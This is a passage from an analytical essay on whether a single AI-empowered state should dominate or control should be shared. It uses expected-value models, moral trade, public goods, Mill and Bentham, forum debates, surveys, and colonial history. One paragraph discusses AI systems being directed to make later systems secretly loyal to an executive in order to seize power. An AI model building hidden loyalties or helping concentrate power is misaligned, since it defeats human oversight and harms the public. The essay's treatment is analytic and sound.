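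How likely this is depends on how fast the AI improves, how long the improvement lasts, and how little the project needs from outsiders. Other countries might check the project by threatening war, or by withholding parts it needs to make chips, until it gave them copies of its AI. A private company is less likely than a government to reach this position, because its own government can watch it and take it over.

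The board's membership affects b, G and B. Unipolar control could belong to a dictator or to an elected government answerable to hundreds of millions of people, and MacAskill and Hadshar think the difference is enormous. Moving from one ruler to a hundred million voters multiplies the number of people represented by a hundred million, while moving from hundreds of millions of voters to all 8 billion people multiplies it by only ten or so. Counting in multiples makes sense if the aim is to represent many moral views, since the hundred-millionth voter probably adds few new ones, but it is a poor measure of fairness, because an elected national government would still leave billions of people without a vote.

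In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that a dictator could not be expected to do well eventually, even with superintelligent advisers to explain what is right. They report that a surprising number of people who read their drafts thought otherwise. Politicians usually choose advisers who share their outlook, and a dictator could choose AI advisers in the same way. He might also avoid arguments that threatened his interests, or accept them and do nothing.

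Wealth doesn't reliably make people generous either. A 5 percent return on the wealth of the world's billionaires would be about $800 billion a year, and they give away about $50 billion. Even someone who owned a galaxy might want another one. MacAskill puts the expected value of the future, provided humanity survives, at only 5 to 10 percent of what it could be. If he is right, a kind and competent dominant power could still miss most of what was possible, so G might not be far above S.

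### Bargains between people who disagree

Shared control could produce more value than any one party would alone, because people who want different things can trade. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine a future in which most people have ordinary moral views and want a pleasant, free society in our own galaxy, while a small group of utilitarians want as many happy lives as possible. The majority could keep the Milky Way and let the utilitarians settle every other reachable galaxy. Both groups would get nearly everything they wanted, whereas if either held all the power, it might give the other nothing.

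Sometimes the same resources can serve two sets of values. For example, if one group cares only about pleasure and another mainly about wisdom, they could build a society whose members are both very happy and very wise. This would be better for each group than dividing the resources in half.

The gains from bargaining are smaller when both sides always want more of everything. Two equal parties of this kind each start with half the resources, so even a perfect bargain can give each at most twice what it had. Groups that seem similar may also find it hard to bargain. Two groups that worship different gods both want worship, but in forms that exclude each other, and either might do better trading with environmentalists.

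Trade also needs a participant who holds the right values, or at least cares about the people affected. Moorhouse and MacAskill list concentrated power as an obstacle because a small group is less likely to include anyone with the correct moral view. This is a good reason to want many participants, but a weaker reason to want a deal between two governments. Washington and Beijing could divide Africa's minerals in a way that satisfied them both. A Kenyan gains from bargaining if she has something to bargain with, or if one of the parties will give something up for her sake.

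### Paying for what everyone values

Another kind of bargain works best with huge numbers of people. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) is about things that many people want for moral reasons but nobody wants enough to pay for alone, such as an end to poverty in distant countries. In its example, a million people each value private luxuries a thousand times as much as some good that everyone cares about. Acting alone, each person buys luxuries. If all agree to buy the shared good instead, each gets a million times as much of it as she could have bought alone, and is a thousand times better off by her own standards.

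A fuller example has 10 billion people and $100 trillion. Each person can spend money on basics such as food and shelter, on private luxuries that only she values (Forethought suggests computer simulations of herself), or on a good that everyone values, such as new civilisations of flourishing people. Her utility is

u = √x + 0.025y + (5 × 10⁻¹²)g

where x is her spending on basics, y is her spending on luxuries, and g is everybody's combined spending on the shared good. She values a dollar of luxuries 5 billion times as much as a dollar of the shared good.

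If people share the money equally but can't coordinate, each has $10,000. Each person spends $400 on basics, because after that another dollar of basics is worth less to them than a dollar of luxuries, and spends the other $9,600 on luxuries. A dictator who owned everything would also spend $400 on basics and the rest on luxuries. But if all 10 billion people agree to contribute to a shared good together, every dollar one person gives comes with almost $10 billion from everyone else. Giving a dollar is then worth 0.05 units of utility to that person, twice as much as spending it on luxuries, so each person spends $100 on basics and $9,900 on the shared good. Each person's utility rises from 260 to 505.

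| Who controls the money | Basics | Private luxuries | Shared good |
|---|---|---|---|
| One dictator | $400 | almost $100 trillion | $0 |
| 10 billion people who can't coordinate | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 |
| 10 billion people who coordinate | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion |

In this example, if power were spread among fewer than 5 billion people, the shared good would get no funding even if they coordinated perfectly. People must also have some way to make one another pay, because each would rather buy luxuries while the others contribute. Forethought looked for voluntary contracts that would solve this problem but found little reason for hope. If a contract needs everyone's signature, one person can block it by refusing, and if it needs only 90 percent, everyone has a reason to be among the 10 percent who don't sign. Forethought concludes that power should be widely spread but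 that governments should still be able to tax.

The result depends on the utility function. If both private and shared goods bring diminishing returns, as with a square root, many coordinated people still spend the most on shared goods. But the dictator now spends more on them than people who can't coordinate, because one person runs out of worthwhile luxuries sooner than 10 billion do.

With other utility functions, a dictator spends the most on the shared good. If each person wants exactly one unit of private goods before anything else, and the world has 100 units, a dictator takes one and spends 99 on the shared good. Ten people who care so little about the shared good that they each take their one unit first, even when they coordinate, spend only 90 on it. Neither coordination nor the spread of power changes total giving if people give a fixed fraction of their income to good causes,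 whatever it achieves. Forethought thinks this is close to how people behave today.

This argument supports giving power to many people, which is not the same as giving it to several states. If five autocrats agreed to match one another's contributions to a shared good, each dollar one gave would bring in only five dollars in total. An autocrat who valued his private projects a thousand times as much as the shared good would still give nothing. A single world government elected by all its citizens might do far better.

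Nationalism can also divert money from goods that everyone values. Forethought considers a nationalist who values her nation's benefit 100 times as much as a good that all humanity values. In a world of 10 billion people, she does better by cooperating with a billion fellow nationalists than with everyone, since 100 times 1 billion is more than 1 times 10 billion. Well-organised nations might therefore spend heavily on national glory and very little on anything foreigners would want.

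### What sharing control can cost

War is the most obvious danger of having several AI powers. Let c be the chance that shared control ends in a catastrophe worth 0, and suppose that it is worth 0.8 otherwise. S is then 0.8 × (1 − c), and with G at 1 and B at 0.2, dominance is better if

b > 0.75 − c

A 12.5 percent chance of catastrophe gives the original threshold of 62.5 percent. Each additional percentage point of risk lowers the threshold a dominant power has to meet by one point. A 0.5 percent yearly chance of ruinous war adds up to about 22 percent over 50 years, which would put the threshold at about 53 percent. A 1 percent yearly chance adds up to nearly 40 percent, which would put it at about 36 percent.

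AI could raise these risks if it made nuclear retaliation less certain. The research institute LawAI expects that countries would then adopt high-risk strategies to keep their ability to strike back. *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (Kimball, 2026) says the United States, China and Russia already want to deploy more long-range nuclear weapons and "more usable" short-range ones, because each sees gaps in its own deterrent.

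Some of this danger, though, comes from one power's attempt to dominate the rest. MacAskill and Hadshar warn that countries left out of a project that might rule them could steal its models, take shortcuts on safety to catch up, or attack its facilities. A war caused by such an attempt lowers F, and only wars that would happen among powers content to share control should lower S.

Threats are a less familiar drawback of shared control. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe Bob, who cares a great deal about animals, and Alice, who doesn't. Alice can threaten to mistreat large numbers of animals unless Bob hands over some of his resources. If he refuses and she carries out the threat, the animals suffer. If he gives in, she uses his resources for things he thinks are worthless. Decent people may lose most of what they have because they are unwilling to make threats themselves.

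Even a few such threats, if carried out, could destroy much of the value of a good world. Suppose that powers spend 98 percent of their resources well and 2 percent on carrying out threats, and that a unit spent on threats does 20 times as much harm as a unit spent well does good. The total value is then 98 − 40 = 58, about 40 percent less than it would be without the threats. Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that all the parties would accept and keep a legal system that reliably prevented this. A dominant power would have no rivals to extort it, but its subjects would have no protection from its own threats.

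Competition can also erode standards that every power would like to keep. Imagine two equally large economies whose governments both want human officials to approve important decisions. One lets AI decide instead and grows by 10 percent a year, while the other grows by 8 percent. After 50 years the first economy is two and a half times the size of the second, and theslower country's government must either copy the faster one or accept shrinking influence. Moorhouse and MacAskill call the extreme case a future that humanity doesn't choose at all. Even if nearly everyone held the same moral view, selection among competing groups would still determine what happened.

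Rivalry has also often improved standards. Governments that treated people badly lost skilled workers to governments that treated them better, which gave rulers a selfish reason to behave decently. If machines do most of the work, rulers will have much less to lose when people leave. Powers could still agree on common standards, but Parfit's two-state trap shows why each would be tempted to cheat if the others couldn't check.

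Shared control may fail to contain a technology that any one power could use to do terrible damage. If each power has a 5 percent chance of releasing it, and their failures are independent, the chance that at least one does so rises from 5 percent with one power to about 23 percent with five and about 64 percent with twenty. Preventing such a disaster is also a public good, so each power has a reason to leave the work to the others. This is probably the best reason to have a single authority over the most dangerous systems.

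But the failures needn't be independent. Powers that can inspect one another may notice mistakes that each would have missed alone. If inspection cut each one's chance of failure to 1 percent, five powers together would be about as safe as one uninspected power, though inspection would have to be very good to achieve that. Some mistakes are also easier to repair when other powers remain unharmed, whereas a dominant power that made one would have nobody outside to stop it or repair the damage.

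### Which inputs matter most

Starting from the original values, raising S by 0.1 raises the threshold by 12.5 percentage points. Raising G by 0.1 lowers it by about 7 points, and raising B by 0.1 lowers it by about 5. The threshold is therefore most sensitive to small changes in S, the value of shared control. Much of the disagreement about that value is about c, the chance of catastrophe. Someone who thinks several AI powers will almost certainly fight should accept dominance by a fairly doubtful ruler, while someone who expects them to coexist as peacefully as France and Germany do now should demand a very good one. Moral trade and jointly funded goods could also raise S, but only if many people have real influence and the powers can make binding agreements.

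B has the widest range, because a permanent tyranny might be far worse than an empty world. If B is −10, the threshold for trusting a dominant power rises to about 97 percent. But shared control could have equally terrible outcomes, such as a war fought with threats against billions of people. If its worst case is also worth −10 and has a 12.5 percent chance, the threshold falls to about 86 percent. As both worst cases get worse, the exact values of good dominance and peaceful sharing matter less and less, and the choice comes to depend almost entirely on whether a dominant power is less likely to turn bad than shared control is to collapse.

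Both chances, b and c, have to cover decades. It is an easy mistake to estimate c over a century but b from the character of the present government. Suppose a power has a 90 percent chance of governing well when it takes control, and a good government then has a 1 percent chance each year of turning permanently bad. After 50 years, the chance that the power still governs well is about 54 percent.

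## The impartial case for backing the most benevolent power

Counting everyone equally doesn't require wanting every state to be equally powerful. If some country is going to dominate the world, and one candidate would treat outsiders much better than the others, an impartialist seems to have a duty to help that candidate win. The argument goes like this:

1. Every person's interests count equally.
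2. Some state will gain a decisive strategic advantage through AI.
3. One of the states that could gain it would treat people outside its borders better than any of the others would.
4. Backing that state makes it more likely to win, and does more good than harm.
5. So everyone should back it, including people who live elsewhere.

Suppose, with invented figures, that citizens of the dominant country would have a welfare of 90, while foreigners would have 50 if the United States dominated and 30 if China did. Given the two countries' populations, average welfare worldwide would be about 52 under American dominance and 40 under Chinese dominance. An impartial Kenyan should then back the United States, and so should an impartial Chinese citizen, even though her own welfare would be 50 under American dominance and 90 under Chinese dominance.

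The argument isn't nationalist, because it doesn't favour any country by name. If the scores of 50 and 30 for foreigners were swapped, Americans would have to back China. If both powers left foreigners at 40, China would score higher, 48.5 to 42, because it has more people. Defending American dominance therefore requires showing that it would be noticeably better for foreigners than Chinese dominance, or that China would treat its own citizens worse than America would treat its own.

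The third premise matters a great deal in practice. A commenter in the forum discussion *Why is it worse for x risk for China to win* says that people who fear a Chinese victory worry mainly that it would make the far future less valuable, and less that it would make an AI takeover more likely.

### Mill and Bentham on ruling others for their own good

Utilitarians have disagreed about this form of argument before. John Stuart Mill spent 35 years working for the East India Company, which governed much of India on Britain's behalf. In *On Liberty* (1859), he called despotism legitimate for governing people he regarded as barbarians, "provided the end be their improvement" and provided it actually improved them. Two years later, in *Considerations on Representative Government*, he observed that more advanced populations were increasingly taking control of the more "backward" ones. He took this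 as given and asked how to make such rule good for its subjects. A supporter of a benevolent AI power reasons in much the same way.

Mill did not think that British elections would make British rule in India benevolent. He wrote that governing one country while answering to the voters of another was despotism. English voters knew little about India, and he feared that they might let it become "a human cattle farm" worked for their profit. He wanted India governed by expert administrators who were protected from English party politics.

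Jeremy Bentham, the founder of modern utilitarianism, had taken the opposite side in *Emancipate Your Colonies!*, which he addressed to the French revolutionaries in 1793. He argued that since they had chosen their own government, they should let other people choose theirs. "Are you the only men who have rights?" he asked. He added that legislators in Paris knew little about distant colonies and had little reason to care about them, and that France would be better off without its colonies. But Bentham wavered too, writing in a postscript dated 1829 that when he thought as a citizen of an empire with 60 million subjects in British India, his opinion was the reverse.

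Mill and Bentham shared a moral theory and disagreed mainly about facts, such as whether distant rulers would know and care enough to govern well. Giving everyone's welfare equal weight can't settle whether to back the most benevolent power in AI, just as it didn't settle their disagreement.

Concern for foreigners can also be a reason to rule them. In *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?*, the April 2025 LessWrong discussion, a commenter called Ben imagined a Chinese AI that thought Confucianism suited China and was content to let everyone else live by worse philosophies. An American AI, he thought, might believe that democracy was right for everybody and that the Taliban were a problem to solve, even if they never bothered America again. Ben much preferred American ideals to Chinese practice, but he thought the universal ambition of those ideals made it more likely that a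 single power would dominate the world.

### Protections that may stop at the border

The case for America in that discussion rests largely on its institutions. They give Americans considerable protection, but a Kenyan needs to know whether they would protect her too.

Elections help her only indirectly, since she can't vote and has to rely on Americans who care what happens to Kenya. Another commenter, JenniferRM, suggested one reason some would care. The United States has people with family roots in almost every country, and most of them feel warmly towards the old country, whereas China's population is overwhelmingly Han Chinese. This probably helps countries with large, well-organised diasporas the most. A different commenter said it had been obvious a year before that a much stronger America would go on supporting its traditional allies, as it did early in the Cold War, but that this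 was no longer obvious.

US courts protect foreigners unevenly. In *Boumediene v. Bush* (2008), the Supreme Court let foreign prisoners at Guantánamo Bay challenge their detention. But in a 2020 case about aid money, it held that foreign citizens outside American territory have no rights under the Constitution. If an American company's AI system crippled a Kenyan woman's bank, she might still be able to sue the company under ordinary law. She would have much less chance of stopping the American government from using such a system against her country.

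A free press helps her more, because news crosses borders. Erich Grunewald argued in the LessWrong discussion that if China developed AGI, the world would be less likely to hear about accidents and reckless decisions. He cited China's suppression of information about the origins of COVID. Someone replied that leading AI laboratories publish little wherever they are. That is a fair point about technical research, but American reporters and whistleblowers can still reveal what a laboratory wants to hide.

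Being able to replace leaders also offers some protection. Jackson Wagner pointed out that America would get a couple of chances to change direction before anyone locked in the long-term future, while China might get none. Afterimage, who is not American and doubted that Trump cared more about the rest of the world than Chinese leaders did, thought the best argument for America was that Trump would be replaced within four years. But elections can also replace a president who cares about foreigners with one who doesn't. And if a country gains a decisive advantage before Trump's term ends in January 2029, the next election may come too late.

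History gives some support to the view that democracies are safer. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* attributes less than 3 percent of deaths from mass violence since 1800 to democracies, compared with 60 percent to totalitarian regimes and 30 percent to other authoritarian ones. Some of the gap exists because democracies were rare for much of that period. The figures also exclude accidental famines. A reader commenting on that report pointed to Indonesia in 1965–66, where between 500,000 and 1 million people died in killings that Western powers encouraged and supported with intelligence. Assigning deaths only to the regime that did the killing can leave out a democracy's role from abroad.

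### How much citizens care about strangers

If elections protect foreigners only through voters' goodwill, the amount of goodwill matters. Cappelen, Enke and Tungodden (2025) measured it in *Universalism* with a survey of nearly 64,000 people in 60 countries. Interviewers asked respondents to divide an imaginary $1,000 between two other people who had the same standard of living. In some questions, one was a relative, friend, neighbour or other member of the respondent's own group, and the other was a stranger from the same country. In another question, one was a stranger from the respondent's country and the other was a stranger from anywhere in the world. Someone who always split the money equally scored 50, and someone who always gave everything to the closer person scored 0.

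China had the lowest average score, at about 26, and Ethiopia had the highest, at 46. The United States ranked 19th, which supports the claim that Americans are more impartial than Chinese people. But Peru ranked 10th and Kenya 16th, both above the United States, so our Kenyan could reply that her compatriots are more impartial than Americans or Chinese people. Rich countries did not score higher than poor ones.

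In the average country, people gave 37.5 percent of the money to the foreigner when the alternative was a compatriot. If a dollar is worth half as much to someone with twice the income (an eta of 1), they counted a compatriot about 1.7 times as much as a foreigner, which is a moderate national priority. The American aid budget of the 1990s implied that a compatriot counted about six times as much on average, and far more when the comparison was with people in the poorest countries. Even the most universalist respondents tended to agree that their government should focus on helping the poor at home, so citizens may be quite fair to foreigners themselves without wanting their government to be.

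The commenter robo argued in the LessWrong discussion that people vary more within countries than between them. Cappelen and colleagues found that nationality explained only 8.4 percent of the variation in scores, though some of the remainder is measurement error. Robo added that individual differences could average out in a large group, so 100 random Americans writing rules for an AI would probably value self-government more than 100 random Chinese people would. David J Higgs replied that bureaucracies are not random samples of the population, and the same is true of presidents and AI executives. In the survey, older people and men gave slightly less to strangers, which is a concern because most heads of government are older men.

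The survey measures relative concern, so a person who cared about nobody could get the top score by splitting the money equally. Still, people who split the money equally were about 6 percentage points more likely to have helped a stranger in the past month than people who gave it all to their own group.

Democracy may make people more universalist. Cappelen and colleagues compared age groups that had lived under democracy for different lengths of time, and migrants from more and less democratic countries, and found that experience of democracy was associated with greater universalism. If the relationship is causal, it strengthens the case for a democratic leader. The evidence is tentative because the result is statistically significant only after the researchers correct for the roughly 7 percent of respondents who seem to have given their answers the wrong way round.

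Other research casts doubt on a simple contrast between East and West. Dea L, another LessWrong commenter, cited Christian Welzel's 2011 study of support for values such as personal autonomy, gender equality and free expression in 87 countries. Japan scored higher than the United States and Britain, and the gap between Asia and the West disappeared once Welzel accounted for education and access to knowledge. These findings make it harder to argue that Chinese culture would produce a harsh ruler whatever government China had, though they concern support for freedom rather than the treatment of foreigners.

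A more disturbing survey, in *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, measured support for eternal punishment. It counted respondents who held three views: that if there was no hell, humanity should create one where the wicked would suffer terribly forever, that evil people should suffer unbearable pain "forever", and that at least 1 percent of humanity deserved this. Between 11 and 14 percent of respondents in the United States, Britain and Pakistan held all three, as did between 19 and 25 percent in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey. These views would become dangerous if an AI were powerful enough to build such a hell.

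The comparison between countries is shaky. The researchers kept only 1,084 of 2,980 participants, after removing those who failed attention checks, admitted answering dishonestly or contradicted themselves. That leaves about 180 people per country, so a figure of 20 percent could easily be off by 6 points in either direction. Before the filtering, a quarter of the Chinese participants had apparently said that at least 58 percent of humanity deserved unbearable pain forever. After the filtering, a quarter said at least 10 percent did. Careless answers were evidently common, and some may have survived the filter. The researchers reply that someone answering at random would rarely meet all three conditions, and that the results held up when they put the excluded participants back in. Even if the difference between China and America is real, about one American in eight met the conditions.

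### Better than the others, or good enough?

Wagner preferred America to China but described both as "very far from the kind of responsible, competent, benevolent entity" he would trust with humanity's future. These views are consistent, because the best available candidate may not be good enough.

*China won't win the AI race but would it be much worse*, a 2026 essay by a citizen of an American ally, reaches a similar position. Its author would probably still prefer American laboratories to manage an age of abundance, but expects them to help entrench an oligarchy, and writes that "a less bad hell is less bad, but it's still hell". The essay cites a Gallup poll in which more people worldwide disapproved than approved of each country's leadership. Anyone who tells foreigners to back either country should explain why so many of them dislike both, although unpopularity doesn't prove that a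 power would govern badly.

Suppose the better power has a 50 percent chance of governing well and its rival a 25 percent chance. With the starting values used earlier, dominance by the better power is worth 0.6, dominance by its rival 0.4, and shared control 0.7. Dominance by the better power is therefore preferable to dominance by its rival, but it would be preferable to sharing only if the better power had more than a 62.5 percent chance of governing well.

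A defender can reply that shared control isn't really on offer, because the rival will seize power if the better state holds back. This is the best reply available, and it can succeed even for a power below the threshold. Let r be the chance that the rival comes to dominate if the better power doesn't. Holding back is then worth

0.4r + 0.7(1 − r) = 0.7 − 0.3r

This is less than 0.6 if r is above one third. So if the better power were sure to succeed, an impartialist should back its dominance whenever the rival's chance of dominating would otherwise be more than one in three. If its success were uncertain, r would have to be higher.

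Panickssery, in *China Derangement Syndrome*, distinguishes several things people might fear from a Chinese victory. China might overthrow Western governments. It might become so rich and admired that other countries copied its system. Or it might make its own regime too strong for the West to overthrow. Only the first would put China in charge of the world, and Panickssery thinks that fear is unfounded because China is not an aggressive nation. A more secure regime might be bad for people in China, but it would preserve a check on American power, which could be good for Kenyans.

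The value of r also depends on what the other side expects. If Washington seeks dominance because it thinks Beijing will, Beijing has more reason to do the same, and each government can then cite the other's behaviour as proof that it was right.

### The value of a longer lead

The second premise sounds most plausible when "lead" means being first to build a powerful system, but the conclusion requires much more than that. Grunewald thought the usual choice was only about how many months ahead America would be. A few months might be enough for dominance if AI were improving explosively, but they might also make very little difference.

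Using the figures above, suppose a policy that lengthens the better power's lead shifts five percentage points of probability from one outcome to another.

| From | To | Change in expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Dominance by the rival | Shared control | +0.015 |
| Dominance by the rival | Dominance by the better power | +0.010 |
| Shared control | Dominance by the better power | −0.005 |

The lead does the most good here if it stops the rival from dominating and leaves control shared. An impartialist could therefore support a lead for defensive reasons and oppose using it to rule the world. She would also have to count any harm done in pursuing the lead. If racing for it raised the risk of a catastrophe worth 0 by two percentage points, the loss would be about 0.014 where control would otherwise have been shared, nearly as much as the largest gain in the table.

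A leader may not have to rush to stay ahead. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that safety rules would change America's position so little that it is uncertain whether they would help or hurt. *China won't win the AI race but would it be much worse* suggests that China stays close to the frontier by learning from the outputs of American models, and compares America to a tow truck that speeds up to stay ahead of the car it is towing. If that is right, moving faster does little to lengthen the lead, but protecting the models better might lengthen it.

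### An advantage held in reserve

A supporter of the benevolent power might propose that the power gain a decisive advantage but use it only in an emergency, such as the invention of the cheap doomsday device mentioned earlier. Bostrom and colleagues call the underlying aim "conditional stabilization", which means that somebody takes drastic measures in time to prevent a catastrophe, but only if a failure of cooperation would otherwise lead to one. Besides surveillance and control of the dangerous technology, the measures might include setting up a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top that can defeat any threat to its supremacy.

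The condition makes the arrangement much easier to defend than permanent rule. As long as governments cooperate well enough, the power leaves them alone, and a Kenyan can live under Kenyan law. Bostrom and colleagues also recommend improving existing institutions so that emergencies become less likely.

Somebody still has to decide when there is an emergency. Suppose a real one occurs in 1 percent of years, and the power recognises nine out of ten of them but also wrongly sees one in 5 percent of the other years. Only about 15 percent of its interventions would be necessary. The arrangement could still be worthwhile, because preventing a catastrophe matters so much. With these numbers, it does more good than harm as long as a needless intervention is less than about 18 percent as bad as the catastrophe. A month of unnecessary surveillance would easily fall below that threshold, but a needless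 singleton that never gave up power might not.

Holding the advantage in reserve would also take constant effort. Rivals would keep improving their own AI, so the power would have to keep restricting their chips or sabotaging their projects, even in years without an emergency. Outsiders might find that hard to distinguish from domination. A joint institution of the kind discussed earlier would reduce the danger of false alarms, though it would act somewhat more slowly.

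### Benevolence without checks

China has fought fewer foreign wars than the United States in recent decades. A commenter in *About the US vs. China argument* asks whether this is because Chinese culture is more peaceful or because America has been more powerful. It is hard to tell from present conduct, since a weaker country may show restraint only because it has to. A similar doubt applies to America, which has also had to worry about nuclear retaliation, allies and trade. A decisive advantage would remove many of the current constraints on whichever country held it.

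It might also weaken democratic checks at home. In the LessWrong discussion, sanyer argued that whoever controlled a superintelligence would gain a decisive advantage over everyone else in their country, which would undermine the checks that make a democracy work. Mako yass replied that a secret seizure of power would need many researchers to join an obviously evil and illegal plot, trust one another completely and never reveal it. Sanyer answered that AI systems could do the researchers' work, and that an executive could order them to make later systems secretly loyal to him. Mako yass's reply is reassuring only while laboratories need large human staffs.

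Thane Ruthenis argued that earlier American administrations might have kept behaving more or less democratically even with overwhelming power, because large bureaucracies tend to carry on as before. But Ruthenis expected the Trump administration, which had been more willing to push against limits on its authority, to take advantage of such power.

Unchecked power could also make a government gentler. *Most Technologies Aren't Races* argues that Xi put Uyghurs in camps because he feared they would revolt, and that nobody could revolt against someone who controlled a technological singularity (a period of AI progress so rapid that nobody can foresee what follows). Such a ruler would not need camps. This is plausible for repression that comes from fear. But some governments persecute people because they think the victims deserve it, and a ruler who wanted to punish sinners forever could do so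 more easily if nobody could interfere. Fear of revolt has also led governments to make concessions, which a ruler with nothing to fear could take back.

Foreigners who back the most benevolent power have to judge it by how it behaves while others can still resist it. If it changes after winning, they will not be able to withdraw their support.

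## How dominant powers have treated foreigners

Nobody has yet seen a country use a decisive strategic advantage in AI, but several countries have had great power over foreigners. How they used it is evidence about benevolence, meaning the weight a power actually gives to outsiders' interests.

Call that weight w. It is 1 if the power counts a foreigner as much as a citizen, and 0 if it ignores her. The power will help foreigners whenever

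w × (benefit to foreigners) > (cost to citizens)

Let w be the weight a dominant power gives to foreigners' welfare relative to its own citizens' welfare. A power that gives up 1 unit of its citizens' welfare to bring foreigners 10 has a w of at least 0.1. If it refuses that trade, or takes 10 units from foreigners so that its citizens can gain 1, its w is below 0.1.

Much of what empires did reveals little about w. A government that builds a railway to move its troops may enrich the people along the line without caring about them. Aid to an ally in a contest with a rival is also ambiguous, because a selfish donor might have sent it too. The most useful cases are those in which a power helped foreigners for little return or did them great harm for a small gain.

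To judge how dominant powers have treated foreigners, it is fairer to choose the powers first, by how much influence they had over foreigners, and then look at the greatest help and the greatest harm each one did. Selecting individual cases can support either verdict, since the Marshall Plan makes dominant powers look kind and King Leopold's Congo makes them look monstrous. The list should include powers outside the West. It should also allow for secrecy, because American archives and newspapers reveal much of what Washington tried to hide, while Chinese and Soviet records are mostly closed. A simple tally of known misdeeds would therefore penalise the more open country.

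### Colonial rule and present incomes

Economists have mostly studied colonial rule by asking how rich the former colonies are now. In *The Colonial Origins of Comparative Development* (2001), Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson argue that Europeans settled and protected property where they could live safely, but set up institutions for extracting wealth where disease was likely to kill them. In their account, these institutions lasted. To separate cause from effect, the economists used the death rates of soldiers, bishops and sailors in the colonies, assuming that these deaths affect incomes today only through the institutions they led to. They estimate that differences in institutions explain about three-quarters of the income gaps between former colonies.

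The economist David Albouy, in *An Investigation of the Settler Mortality Data*, objects that 36 of the 64 countries in the sample were given death rates from other countries, often on mistaken evidence. He adds that the rates for labourers, bishops and soldiers (who were often on campaign) aren't comparable, and that the original study combined them in a way that favoured its theory. When he corrects for both problems, the relationship is no longer robust. Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson (2011), in *Hither Thou Shalt Come, But No Further*, accept that a few very high death rates could sway the result, but find that it holds when they limit the influence of those rates.

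This dispute is about how much institutions matter for income. The evidence about w comes from the history itself, which Albouy's objection mostly doesn't affect. The same European governments set up elected assemblies and secure property rights where their own people lived, and used forced labour or plunder in many places where they didn't. Even the "good" colonies were good for settlers, as in Australia, which is rich today but where Aboriginal people lost their land and most of their population through colonisation. A country's present income is that of the people who live there now, who may not be descended from the people its colonisers ruled.

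This problem also affects the best-known evidence on the other side. In *Colonialism and Modern Income*, Feyrer and Sacerdote (2009) studied about 80 islands in the Atlantic, Pacific and Indian Oceans and found that those that spent longer as European colonies are richer today. Europeans might have kept the most promising islands longest, so Feyrer and Sacerdote used wind patterns to isolate the effect of colonial rule. Wind made some islands easier for sailing ships to reach, and it has little direct effect on income now. But on many Caribbean islands, violence, disease and forced labour destroyed most of the original population, and today's residents largely descend from people whom Europeans enslaved and shipped there. These islands' present wealth is therefore a poor measure of how the colonisers treated outsiders.

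Feyrer and Sacerdote report that years as a colony after 1700 did more for modern income than earlier years. In an early draft of their paper, time under British, French or Dutch rule was associated with higher incomes, while time under Spanish or Portuguese rule had no effect. This gives some support to the view that it matters a great deal which country dominates.

A ruler can leave something useful behind without meaning to, as the Dutch did in Java. Under the Cultivation System, which began in about 1830, they made Javanese villages grow sugar cane for government-backed factories. At its height, the system supplied roughly a third of the Dutch government's revenue. In *The Development Effects of the Extractive Colonial Economy*, Dell and Olken (2017) compared villages just inside the area that had to supply a factory with villages just outside it. The villages inside have more schools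 and more educated people today. Places near the old factories are also more industrialised and richer than similar places where the Dutch could have built a factory but didn't. But Dell and Olken note that colonial powers typically organised production to maximise their own returns, and the Dutch would have built the factories even if their w had been 0.

### Famine in British India

Deaths that a government could have prevented are better evidence. In Al Jazeera's *How British colonialism killed 100 million Indians in 40 years*, Dylan Sullivan and Jason Hickel report that India's recorded death rate rose from 37.2 per 1,000 in the 1880s to 44.2 in the 1910s. Taking the 1880s rate as normal, they estimate about 50 million excess deaths between 1880 and 1920. For their upper estimate of 165 million, reported in The Friday Times, they assume that India's death rate without colonial rule would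 have been about the same as early modern England's.

The estimate depends mainly on which death rate counts as normal, and neither baseline isolates the effect of British policy. India was already poor and under British rule in the 1880s, so the lower figure might miss earlier damage. But influenza killed more than 10 million Indians in 1918–19, and it would have killed millions under any government. The economic historian Tirthankar Roy puts more of the blame for India's famines on geography and the limited capacity of governments at the time. Hickel replies in *On the mortality crises in India under British rule*, arguing that the crisis continued well into the twentieth century, with 29 to 89 million excess deaths between 1900 and 1920 alone.

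Two famines in the 1870s show w more clearly than either total, because the same official managed relief in both. When crops failed in Bihar in 1873–74, Sir Richard Temple imported more than 400,000 tons of rice from Burma, and hardly anyone starved. Critics attacked him for extravagance. Three years later, the government sent him to oversee spending during a larger famine in southern India, and he cut the ration on relief works to about a pound of grain a day and a small cash payment. The viceroy, Lord Lytton, refused to restrict grain exports. More than 5 million people died. The southern famine would have been harder to relieve, but the relief in Bihar had shown that the government could save lives when it was willing to pay.

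### Three empires outside Western Europe

Japan promised to free Asia from Western rule. Under Japanese rule, life expectancy in Taiwan rose from under 30 to over 40 in about three decades. But Japan also took a growing share of Korea's rice while Koreans ate less of it, and sent hundreds of thousands of Koreans to forced labour during the Second World War. In Vietnam in 1944–45, Japanese and French officials requisitioned rice as a famine developed. The famine killed between several hundred thousand and 2 million people.

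China's Qing empire destroyed the Dzungars of Central Asia in the 1750s. After a revolt, the Qianlong emperor ordered his generals to exterminate them. Most of the roughly 600,000 Dzungars died, many from smallpox, and the Qing resettled the land with other peoples. The emperor wanted a secure frontier and had no need of Dzungar labour.

A dominant power can become quite generous with goods while ruthlessly keeping political control, as the Soviet Union did in Eastern Europe. After 1945, it shipped factories, railway track and raw materials home from the region. The economist Paul Marer valued what it took in the first decade at about $14 billion. By the 1970s, it was selling its allies oil below world prices and paying generously for their manufactures, although economists disagree about how large this subsidy was. But it never offered them political control. Its army crushed the Hungarian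 uprising in 1956, killing about 2,500 people, and occupied Czechoslovakia in 1968 to stop the government's reforms.

### The United States after 1945

The United States put about $13 billion into Western Europe through the Marshall Plan, at about the time the Soviet Union was taking $14 billion out of Eastern Europe. The plan cost Americans a little over 1 percent of national income a year for four years. Washington wanted customers for American exports and governments that would resist communism, so a fairly selfish country might have done the same. But the Soviet Union faced the same rivalry and did not give on this scale. The comparison favours the United States, though the war had killed some 27 million Soviet citizens and wrecked much of their country, while the American economy had boomed.

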